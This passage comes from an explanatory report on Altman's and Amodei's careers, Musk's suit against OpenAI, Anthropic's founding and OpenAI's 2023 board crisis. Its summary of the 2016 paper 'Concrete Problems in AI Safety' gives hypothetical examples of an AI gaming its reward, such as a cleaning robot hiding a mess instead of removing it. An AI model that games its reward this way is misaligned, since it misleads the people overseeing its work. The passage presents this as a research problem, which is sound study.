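Altman lost his job at Y Combinator as a result of the appointment, though people disagree about how. The firm announced on 8 March 2019 that he would move from president to chairman, but he never became chairman, and the firm later removed the reference to the new role. In November 2023 the Washington Post reported that Graham had flown from Britain to San Francisco to push Altman out, because colleagues thought he was neglecting the firm and putting his own interests first. Graham denied in 2024 that anyone had fired Altman. He said that Jessica Livingston,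 his wife and a co-founder of the firm, had told Altman he could not run both organisations, and that Altman had agreed to choose. The two accounts agree that Altman did not leave entirely on his own initiative, but differ over whether his colleagues had lost confidence in him.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In return, OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for commercializing new technology. OpenAI would license some of its systems to Microsoft, but not AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when it had built AGI. Three years earlier, Microsoft had offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, on terms that included promoting Microsoft's products. Musk said the terms made him feel "nauseous", and Altman got Microsoft to drop the promotion requirement. By 2019, OpenAI needed far more computing power and was much less able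 to refuse a supplier's terms.

### Altman's money and his belief in scale

Sutskever made the technical case for scale in 2017, and in 2020 OpenAI researchers including Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan published scaling laws for language models. Altman contributed by raising very large sums on the strength of this idea before there was a product to sell. In December 2018 he told Musk he hoped to have a model that could write short stories and hold a good conversation within a year. ChatGPT arrived nearly four years later. OpenAI had little revenue in the meantime, but Altman kept finding investors willing to wait.

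Altman's admirers have a good argument that OpenAI survived because of him. In the same month, Musk put the chance that OpenAI would matter compared with Google, without a dramatic change, at "0%. Not 1%." Seven months later, Altman secured Microsoft's first $1 billion. But someone else might have been able to raise the money too. Brockman had written in January 2018 that investors had a "very large appetite", and four or five companies were interested by that March.

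Critics reply that the money changed OpenAI's purpose. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI promised to concentrate on research rather than commercial products. Apart from minor sources of income such as licensing, it hoped to work out how to make money only after it had created safe AGI. It began selling access to a language model, GPT-3, in June 2020 and subscriptions to ChatGPT in February 2023. Paid access to GPT-3 might count as licensing, but a subscription service for the general public is hard to fit into that exception. Amodei and several colleagues left in 2020 and 2021 to found Anthropic.

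Other complaints concern his honesty. In October 2022 Musk called OpenAI's $20 billion valuation "a bait and switch", and Altman answered that he had no shares in the company and never had. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss that he had a "tiny sliver" through an old Y Combinator fund, and had once held some through another investment firm. These holdings were too small to explain his decisions, but his answer to Musk was not strictly true.

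### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California court in February 2024, withdrew the case in June and filed a new one in federal court that August. He later added Microsoft as a defendant. His central claim was breach of charitable trust, meaning that he had given money for a particular charitable purpose and the defendants had used it for something else. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped them.

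According to the Associated Press (2026), the trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, when investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Musk told the court that Altman "stole a charity". His lawyers argued that the defendants had turned the non-profit into a "shell" by moving its staff and intellectual property into the company, and had abandoned its commitments to safety and openness after Microsoft's $10 billion deal in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had supported a for-profit company himself, that his donations had no conditions, and that he was trying to hurt a competitor of xAI. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the non-profit.

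The written evidence about Altman was mixed. In 2017 he opposed giving Musk control and said he supported the non-profit, but by the following spring he was designing a company for investors. Brockman's private notes from November 2017, made public before the trial, were more damaging. He wrote that it would be a lie to say they were committed to the non-profit if they became a for-profit company three months later. Sutskever confirmed in pretrial testimony that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". But he wrote it for the board that dismissed Altman in 2023, and it was mostly about how Altman managed his executives.

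On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had filed the case four years after his last contribution, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. Each claim could survive only if the harm occurred after a cut-off date, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. This was difficult for Musk to show because Altman had emailed him a draft announcement in March 2019 that described the capped returns and mentioned that the new company already employed most of OpenAI's staff. The draft supported Musk's complaint that the non-profit had become a shell, but it also meant that he had known about the change for more than five years before he sued. His only recorded response at the time was to ask OpenAI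 to make clear that he had no financial interest in the company.

The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure (Fortune, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury also did not have to consider Microsoft's role or OpenAI's argument that Musk had behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business. Altman therefore remained head of OpenAI without a court deciding whether he had betrayed the charity he helped to found.

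Musk called the decision a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that he would struggle. She had said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. The Ninth Circuit often takes more than a year to decide a case, so a ruling before 2027 was unlikely. Musk's xAI has taken a separate case to the same court. The company accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres by hiring xAI's staff, and a lower court has dismissed the case twice.

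## How did Dario Amodei come to lead Anthropic?

Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since he and six colleagues left OpenAI to found it in the winter of 2020–21. Unlike Altman, he came to the job as a working researcher, and his team at OpenAI had built GPT-3, from which ChatGPT descends. The founders justified their new lab by arguing that other people would build powerful AI anyway, so more careful people should be among the builders. Altman had made much the same case for OpenAI to Musk in 2015.

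### From physics to neural networks

Amodei grew up in San Francisco and cared about little but mathematics and physics, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, a profile based on more than two dozen interviews. He entered Caltech in 2001, moved to Stanford and then began a doctorate in theoretical physics at Princeton. In 2006 his father died of a rare illness, and Amodei switched to biology. He says the disease killed half its patients at the time, but within four years a new treatment let doctors cure 95% of them. He tells this story when critics call him a "doomer" who wants to hold AI back.

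Amodei's doctoral work was on the retina, where he could record from a whole population of nerve cells at once. He was dissatisfied with the existing instruments, so he helped invent a better sensor. His supervisor, Michael Berry, calls him the most talented graduate student he ever had, but says Amodei's interest in technology and teamwork did not suit a system that rewards individual achievement. The thesis won a national prize in 2011, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei* (2024).

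Amodei then went back to Stanford to look for proteins that reveal spreading cancer. He came to think that biology was too complicated for people to understand without help, and that machine learning might one day do the work of thousands of researchers. In November 2014 he joined Baidu, the Chinese search company, which had given the AI researcher Andrew Ng $100 million to build a lab. Ng's team was unsure about hiring a biologist until an engineer, Greg Diamos, read some of Amodei's code and spoke up for him.

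The Baidu team worked on speech recognition. As they used larger models, more data and more computing power, errors fell along what Amodei remembers as "very smooth trends". Disputes over control of the technology later broke up the lab. Amodei attended the 2015 dinner at which Musk, Altman and others discussed what became OpenAI, but he had doubts and went to Google Brain instead. He left Google after ten months and joined OpenAI in mid-2016.

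### Safety problems and scaling laws

While at Google, Amodei wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Chris Olah and four others. Much of the writing on dangerous AI at the time concerned hypothetical superintelligence. This paper was about accidents that ordinary design mistakes could cause, and it used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems that researchers could already study:

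- The robot knocks over a vase because its designers rewarded it only for cleaning quickly.
- It covers up a mess instead of removing it, because its reward depends on seeing no mess.
- Its owners cannot check everything it does, so it has to learn good behaviour from occasional feedback.
- It experiments with a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- It learns habits in an office that are dangerous in a factory.

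None of these requires a malicious or superhuman machine. At OpenAI, Amodei helped develop a partial remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second program learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the developers train the model to produce outputs that this program rates highly. The method also made language models much more pleasant to use, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, points out that several of the company's commercial successes began as safety projects.

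The other half of his outlook came from the curves he had seen at Baidu. In 2017 he wrote a 26-page internal paper, "Big Blob of Compute", which argued that machine intelligence depends mainly on scale. This comes from 龙, in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese summary of an Atlantic article by Kevin Roose. In January 2020 Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and six others at OpenAI put numbers on the idea in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and measured how well each predicted the next piece of a text. When data and training time were not the bottleneck, the results fitted a simple formula:

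L = (N₀ / N)^0.076

L is the model's average prediction error, N is its number of adjustable values, and N₀ is a constant fitted to the results. Doubling the model's size cuts the error by about 5%, and making the model a hundred times larger cuts the error by about 30%. The researchers found similar formulas for data and computing power, and some of the trends held across a ten-million-fold range.

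Each further 5% therefore requires another doubling, so progress by this route is expensive. But the gains are predictable, so a lab can estimate from cheap experiments what an expensive model will achieve. Amodei recalled in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that his group measured the trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train and forecast that the trends would continue up to $10 billion. GPT-3, roughly a hundred times the size of GPT-2, was an early test of that forecast. OpenAI gave his team more than half of its computing power to build it, and the model could write simple code, summarise and translate.

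The formula predicts errors in predicting text, but not which abilities will appear as those errors fall. Amodei himself went further, expecting larger models to improve at all kinds of mental work, with serious consequences for the economy and national security. DeepMind's Chinchilla study later corrected some of the 2020 paper's advice, but the broader expectation that scale would improve models has held up well. That expectation also made the safety problems more urgent to Amodei. Jack Clark, who ran policy at OpenAI, told Big Technology that Amodei looked at the technology "and assumed it would work", and that anyone who assumes this has to worry about safety.

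### Why they left OpenAI

Amodei usually attributes his departure from OpenAI to a loss of trust. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that OpenAI's leaders accepted the case for scale but did not take seriously the need to build the technology carefully. He told Big Technology more bluntly that people who work for a leader who is not honest or sincere are "just contributing to something bad". In June 2026 he said there was no point in arguing when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", as quoted by Business Today (2026). He rejects the common story that his group rebelled against OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, calling it "false", according to Exame's *Os dissidentes do ChatGPT*.

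People on OpenAI's side describe a struggle for control. Some colleagues thought Amodei was using safety to take over the company, and found him secretive and dismissive of projects he did not believe in. Greg Brockman traced the split to an argument in early 2016 at the San Francisco house Amodei shared with his sister Daniela, according to a Wall Street Journal reconstruction carried by To Vima. Brockman wanted to tell the whole country what was coming, while Amodei wanted to tell the government first. A spokesperson for OpenAI told Big Technology that AI should benefit everyone, "not just those who say it's too risky for anyone but themselves". Altman has not publicly answered each of Amodei's charges, but Fortune (2026) reported that he rejected similar ones under oath at the Musk trial in May 2026 and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

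Later reporting gives both sides some support. The earliest serious quarrel was over what insiders called the Countries plan. In late 2017 an adviser Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could help rival labs and governments coordinate. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money. Five people told Roose that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed auctioning rights to OpenAI's future AGI among the United States and other powers. They reasoned that governments would eventually take the technology from private companies anyway. In December Amodei wrote to them that the plan would worsen an arms race, and he considered resigning. OpenAI denies that it ever considered selling AGI to any country, and says it only briefly considered becoming an international project.

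Altman then made promises that were hard to reconcile. In 2018 he assured Amodei that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, but Amodei soon learned that Altman had told those two they could fire him if he did the job badly. During the talks over Microsoft's first $1 billion, Amodei wanted to protect the promise in OpenAI's charter to help a safer rival. A merger was the most likely way to help, so he insisted that Microsoft have no power to block one. Altman told him that Microsoft had refused, but Amodei came to believe that Altman had misrepresented the talks. Amodei calls the Microsoft story false even though the deal clearly mattered, perhaps because he objected to its terms and to what Altman told him about them, not to taking the money.

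But much of the fighting was about status. Amodei resented being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama and thought Altman played down his work. He and Daniela kept Brockman off the language project, and she offered to stop co-leading it rather than let him join. In late 2019 Altman made Amodei vice president of research and promised him as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever received. Some months later Altman accused the siblings of encouraging complaints about him to the board. He named another executive as his source, but when Daniela called that executive into the room, the woman knew nothing about it. Altman then denied having said it.

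In late 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said that he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. Neither condition was a safety rule, so they could be read as a bid for power, but they would also make sense for someone who thought the chief executive was dishonest and wanted a way around him. The reporters relied mostly on unnamed insiders with loyalties of their own. However, the complaint about Altman's shifting assurances is close to what Brockman and Sutskever, who were on the other side of this quarrel, wrote to him in 2017.

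The seven had already discussed money, chips and recruits in a private chat group, according to 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), another summary of Roose's article. They called the negotiations "The Divorce". The two sides argued over how many employees the group could take, whether it could take research documents, how long each side had to avoid poaching the other's staff, and whether they could criticise each other in public. At an all-staff video meeting in December, Clark had just typed that he loved everyone when OpenAI removed the seven from the call and locked their laptops. Nearly a dozen employees left within weeks.

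### The co-founders and their first investors

Daniela Amodei led the exit talks with the group's lawyers. She had worked at the payments company Stripe and then at OpenAI, where she managed engineers, recruited staff and became vice president of safety and policy. She calls herself a generalist, and told the interviewer in McDowell (2026) that people who look at her background might wonder what she is good at. As president, she has run much of the business while her brother has concentrated on research and strategy.

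Most of the others had worked on the research behind GPT-3. Kaplan, a physics professor, leads Anthropic's science. McCandlish, also a physicist, has held senior technical posts. Brown, who led the engineering of GPT-3, is now responsible for computing power. Olah founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Clark, a former journalist, took charge of policy. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, all seven were still at the company when it filed to go public, and Dario Amodei shares control with the other six through the founders' LLC and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

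Many of their first backers had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good by using evidence and multiplying the size of each possible benefit by its probability. By that reasoning, even a small chance of human extinction justifies spending a great deal of money to prevent it, so many effective altruists gave priority to AI risk. Jaan Tallinn, who had also invested in DeepMind, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune finances Open Philanthropy, took part. Karnofsky, who helped create Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei and had sat on OpenAI's board.

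The largest early investor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who invested a reported $500 million for 13.56% of the company. A court later convicted him of fraud. Amodei says he saw enough warning signs to give Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and keep him off the board.

APPSO's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), which summarises a New York Times profile, reports that Amodei denies being an effective altruist but agrees with some of the movement's ideas. A friend from Caltech remembers him seriously discussing how many chickens' lives equal one human life. The movement's donors mattered most at the start, when Anthropic had nothing to sell. By mid-2025 the company had raised nearly $20 billion, including $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google.

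### The case for building it

Amodei had considered moving to DeepMind, whose safety research he respected, until Kaplan suggested starting a company, according to Znews' *Cuộc đối đầu lớn nhất trong giới AI*, a Vietnamese account of Roose's book. The founders at first meant Anthropic to be a safety laboratory, not a maker of commercial products. Their argument for a lab at the frontier holds only if several premises are all true.

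The founders' argument starts from the claim that powerful AI is coming whatever any one group does. This was a reasonable forecast in 2020. The founders had helped publish the scaling laws, and OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were all pursuing AGI. But the forecast was about what a fairly small number of people would choose to do, and some of them were building AI because they had made the same forecast.

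The argument also assumes that careful developers can change the outcome. Another careful lab adds little if AI will turn out safe, or dangerous, no matter who builds it. Amodei takes a middle view. He told CFR that developers "grow" models more than they build them, so the results are hard to predict, but that research and testing can make the models more reliable.

The founders then had to show why such people should work at the frontier and not in a university. Some dangerous abilities appear only in the most capable models, and outsiders usually cannot inspect those models closely. Anthropic's interpretability team is an example of what access allows. Amodei says the company funded the team's work for about four years without commercial return and published all of it. Researchers can still do a lot with smaller models, though, and a lab could in principle study a frontier model without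 selling it.

Amodei justifies competing with other AI companies by the influence it could give Anthropic over them. He talks of a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a successful company's safety practices, and he told the Hertz Foundation that he hoped Anthropic's existence would make other organisations "become more like us". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had a commercial reason to attack Amodei for wanting to restrict chip sales to China, says Amodei thinks that only Anthropic should build AI. That is an unfair account of Amodei's argument, which depends on rivals copying Anthropic. They are likely to do so only if Anthropic succeeds, and to succeed it needs customers, investors and models at least as good as theirs.

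All of this depends on the founders staying more careful than their competitors under that pressure. Outsiders in 2021 had less reason to accept this premise than any of the others, because OpenAI's founders had believed the same of themselves.

Amodei's comparison of himself with Szilard follows the same reasoning. Szilard pressed for an American bomb only after he had failed to keep the physics secret, because he feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. The history is not entirely reassuring, since Germany never came close to a bomb, and Szilard's 1945 petition against using the weapon on Japan failed because the decision by then belonged to the government and the army. Roose told CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* that he considers Amodei's argument sincere and not a marketing stunt, but VandeHei finds it unclear whether the reckless people Amodei wants to beat are in China or at OpenAI.

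### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

Critics reply that a new competitor gives everyone else a reason to hurry. d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, accuses the company of hastening the catastrophe it claims to be averting. Amodei himself raised a related objection in 2017, when he warned that the Countries plan would feed an arms race. Joining DeepMind would have put his group at the frontier without adding another lab. Anthropic also grew larger than some of its backers expected. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and an early investor, told Big Technology that Amodei had promised to lead a very small company, "which he did not".

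Anthropic's best evidence in reply is its delay in releasing Claude. It had a version ready before ChatGPT came out, and Amodei says the company held it back for roughly six months, partly because it did not want to start a race. He thinks the delay hurt Anthropic's business. He also says Anthropic was the first to publish a Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, and that other labs followed within months. A smaller example of restraint, described in its prospectus, is that the company chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety.

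The delay shows that the founders were willing to give up an advantage at least once, when the company was small. It did not prevent the race, because OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, which alarmed Google. The charge that Anthropic started the commercial race is therefore weak, but the charge that it has since sped it up is much stronger. By 2026 its lead in AI that writes software was putting pressure on both OpenAI and Google. Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's safety rules, but they have also tried to match its most profitable product, and the founding argument works only if the first effect outweighs the second.

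## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023?

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman because its members no longer trusted what he told them. Amodei's group had left the company three years earlier with much the same complaint. The directors had clear legal authority to remove Altman, but within five days he was chief executive again, and three of the four who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

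### The board's legal power

In 2023 a non-profit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the company that employed OpenAI's staff and raised money from investors. A non-profit has no owners. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as a paid expert for Musk at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that a non-profit's directors owe their loyalty to its mission, and that choosing and judging the chief executive is one of their most important tasks. He added that they may dismiss the chief executive if they decide he is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

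Investors had accepted this arrangement in their agreements with OpenAI. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. It did have a say over some "Major Decisions", including mergers and changes to the company's structure, according to an internal OpenAI memo described by GeekWire. The board did not consult Microsoft before dismissing Altman, and those rights did not require it to.

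The board had six members when it dismissed Altman. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. None of the three held shares in the company. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with him. Three other directors had left earlier in 2023, which gave Sutskever and the three outsiders a majority.

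### From 17 to 22 November

The four signed the termination on Thursday 16 November, according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. That night they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. At noon on Friday, California time, they told Altman he was dismissed and immediately announced it. Murati had called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, only 10 to 15 minutes earlier.

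The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave in the announcement was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board's work. The directors gave no example. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on the staff. He resigned within hours, as did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a few others.

By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that hiring all of OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, or more than $30 million per employee.

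On Sunday the directors were still talking to Altman about a return. *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023) reported that Murati was planning to rehire him and Brockman. That night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, and told staff that it stood by its decision to dismiss Altman. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. On Monday *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023) reported that the two men "now work for Microsoft", but neither ever worked there.

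On Monday, OpenAI's employees sent the board a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Press reports first counted about 500 signatures and then more than 700, from a staff of about 770. Field puts the final number above 750. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, four days after signing the termination. According to Fortune, he testified in 2026 that he had signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati asked Nadella that morning for a public statement of support so that OpenAI would not "lose researchers to Demis or Elon".

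Nadella said publicly that "surprises are bad" and that OpenAI's governance would have to change (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). On Tuesday he and two colleagues discussed possible new directors with Altman by text message. GeekWire found in a later, less redacted copy of the messages that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business.

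Altman proposed a board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought it "too risky" to let Summers decide Altman's future, but Altman accepted him. OpenAI announced the deal late on Tuesday 21 November, Pacific time. Altman returned as chief executive without a seat on the board and agreed to an investigation of the events.

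### What the directors held against him

Toner told the court that the dismissal had no single cause. She described a pattern in Altman's conduct involving his honesty and resistance to oversight. In a May 2024 podcast, reported by Fortune (2024), she accused him of withholding information from the board, misrepresenting events at the company and sometimes lying outright. She gave four main examples, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

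- **ChatGPT.** Toner and McCauley learned of its release in November 2022 from Twitter. Altman answered that it was a low-key research preview, that the underlying model had been available for about eight months, and that the board had been discussing a chat product. He conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about the launch. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, an essay sceptical of her case, points out that hardly anyone expected ChatGPT to be so popular, and that there is no public evidence of a rule requiring Altman to report such a release.
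- **The OpenAI Startup Fund.** Altman legally owned this fund, which invests in other companies, and Toner says he did not tell the board. OpenAI says it put the fund in his name temporarily, for speed, and that he had no financial interest in it. If so, he failed to disclose something the board should have known, but did not enrich himself.
- **Safety procedures.** Toner says Altman several times gave the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. Murati's testimony describes a similar incident. She said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, according to Futurism.
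- **Toner's research paper.** In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude. Altman wanted her off the board. The New York Times reported that he told other directors McCauley wanted this too, which McCauley called "absolutely false".

The safety example matters most to OpenAI's mission because part-time directors cannot test a model themselves and depend on what managers tell them. Altman had a reasonable complaint about the paper. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a serving director to write, and at one point supported removing her from the board. But Altman is accused of misleading her colleagues to get his way. The directors have never published the notes they compared.

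In his 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He wrote it at the independent directors' request and sent it as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear". One complaint was that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Another was that during the quarrels of 2020, when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, Altman had neither agreed nor refused.

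Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he had checked very little of this. Most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. He had included the claim that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, which Murati had heard from another executive and passed on to him. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo, the model in the safety example, had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

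In September 2022, Murati gave Altman a written list of complaints about constant panic and shifting priorities. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she testified that he said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and was at times deceptive with her. She called her concerns "completely management related", though, and said she had wanted him to remain chief executive. But Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

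McCauley also testified that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. The complaint that he gave conflicting assurances is well supported because it came from people who wanted different things, and it matches what Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him in 2017 and what Amodei said later. The specific incidents are weaker evidence because so many of them reached the board through one executive in 2023.

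### Altman's reply and the law firm's review

Altman said in May 2024 that he disagreed "very significantly" with Toner's recollection. At the trial two years later, he denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. According to OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, they found that a breakdown of trust had caused the dismissal and that the board's public statement accurately gave its reasons. They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without warning important parties, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

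Altman's supporters took this as vindication, but a board may dismiss a chief executive even when it has no obligation to do so. The lawyers also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. That is compatible with Toner's account if her complaint was that the directors could not find out how well the safety procedures worked, rather than that a particular model was dangerous.

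OpenAI never published the review's full findings, and the two men who commissioned it had joined the board under a deal that Altman helped negotiate. Toner and McCauley complained in The Economist that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify its conclusion. Their own board's announcement of Altman's dismissal in November 2023 also gave few specifics.

### Why the formal power failed

The law and a company's rules may give a board formal power to dismiss its chief executive, but that power is usable only if the dismissal lasts and leaves the board with a working organisation. In June 2023 Altman told Bloomberg that the board could fire him and that this was important. California Insider reports from the trial that he later said on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this "its own kind of governance failure".

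The staff had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. In the autumn of 2023 OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares to investors led by the firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. The dismissal put that sale in doubt, and a collapse would have left employees with shares that nobody wanted to buy. The independent directors held no shares. OpenAI had designed it that way to protect their judgement, but it also meant that they were risking only other people's money.

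Loyalty also mattered. That weekend, before Nadella made his public offer, Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

Microsoft then made it easier for employees to carry out their threat to leave. Employees who resign in protest usually give up their pay, their unvested shares and the equipment they need. Microsoft offered them jobs and promised to match their pay. It already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and owned the computers on which OpenAI trained its models. Nadella testified that hiring everyone "was definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for them to join competitors.

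The directors did little to persuade anyone. They told the staff almost nothing beyond their first statement, and Murati pressed them to justify the decision more fully. Bloomberg reported that even Shear, their own choice, was prepared to leave unless they documented their reasons. Sutskever and Murati could have explained much of the case to their colleagues, but neither did so in public. Toner said Murati had "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her own complaints had influenced the decision.

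The board also had no successor ready. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Murati had less than a day's notice and served from 17 to 19 November, and Shear served from 19 to 21 November. During those days, the directors held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge of both. Sutskever recalled that he was very unhappy with the idea but that the other directors were much more supportive. He said the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and he did not know which side had approached the other first.

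Most of these failures came from the need for secrecy. The directors could not prepare a successor, reassure Microsoft or test the evidence without talking to more people, any of whom might have warned Altman in time for him to rally support before the vote. Secrecy helped the directors win the vote, but it also meant they had few allies the next day.

The directors could still have refused to resign. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that destroying it would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. Her answer is defensible in principle, since a charity whose purpose is safe AI might rightly close a company that has become dangerous. But closing OpenAI in November 2023 would not have stopped its work, because Altman and most of the researchers would have continued it at Microsoft, which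 had no charter putting humanity ahead of shareholders.

### Was the decision wrong, or only the way the board carried it out?

Some people close to the events think the board made a defensible decision but handled it badly. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. Toner puts much of the blame on Murati, who in her view was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Murati had defended the dismissal on the first afternoon, fewer people might have signed the letter. But she had wanted Altman to stay, so the board had misjudged the person it had chosen to replace him.

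Others think the board was wrong. Scott told colleagues on the Sunday that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss", and largely attributed the dismissal to that conflict. The directors relied on claims they had not checked and gave Altman no hearing. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, kept him in his job. Their judgement deserves some weight, although they also knew that most of the directors who dismissed him had lost their seats.

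A third view is that even a well-prepared non-profit board could never have used its power against a chief executive on whom the staff and the main investor depended. The events fit this view but do not prove it. Microsoft mainly wanted to keep the researchers away from competitors, and it might have accepted a new leader who could hold them together. A board with documented evidence, a willing successor and a postponed share sale would have had a better chance.

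The evidence best supports a mixture of the first and third views. The directors had serious reasons to distrust Altman, and they made avoidable mistakes. But even a competent board would have needed the consent of people who had no obligation to it.

### The board afterwards

D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman to keep his seat. Brockman returned to the company but not to the board. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

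Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, on the day OpenAI published the summary of the review. Three new directors joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who then ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. Summers resigned in November 2025 after the release of his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. By May 2026 the non-profit's board had eight members, including Altman, according to Courthouse News.

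The new directors had more experience of running large organisations than the people they replaced. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she worried they lacked "the same kind of safety experience". OpenAI partly answered that concern in August 2024 by appointing Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, to the board. He now chairs its safety committee.

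## What do the three say AGI is, when do they expect it, and what do they want it for?

Hassabis, Altman and Amodei set different thresholds for AGI, so two of them could agree on what a system can do but not on whether it is AGI.

### Three definitions

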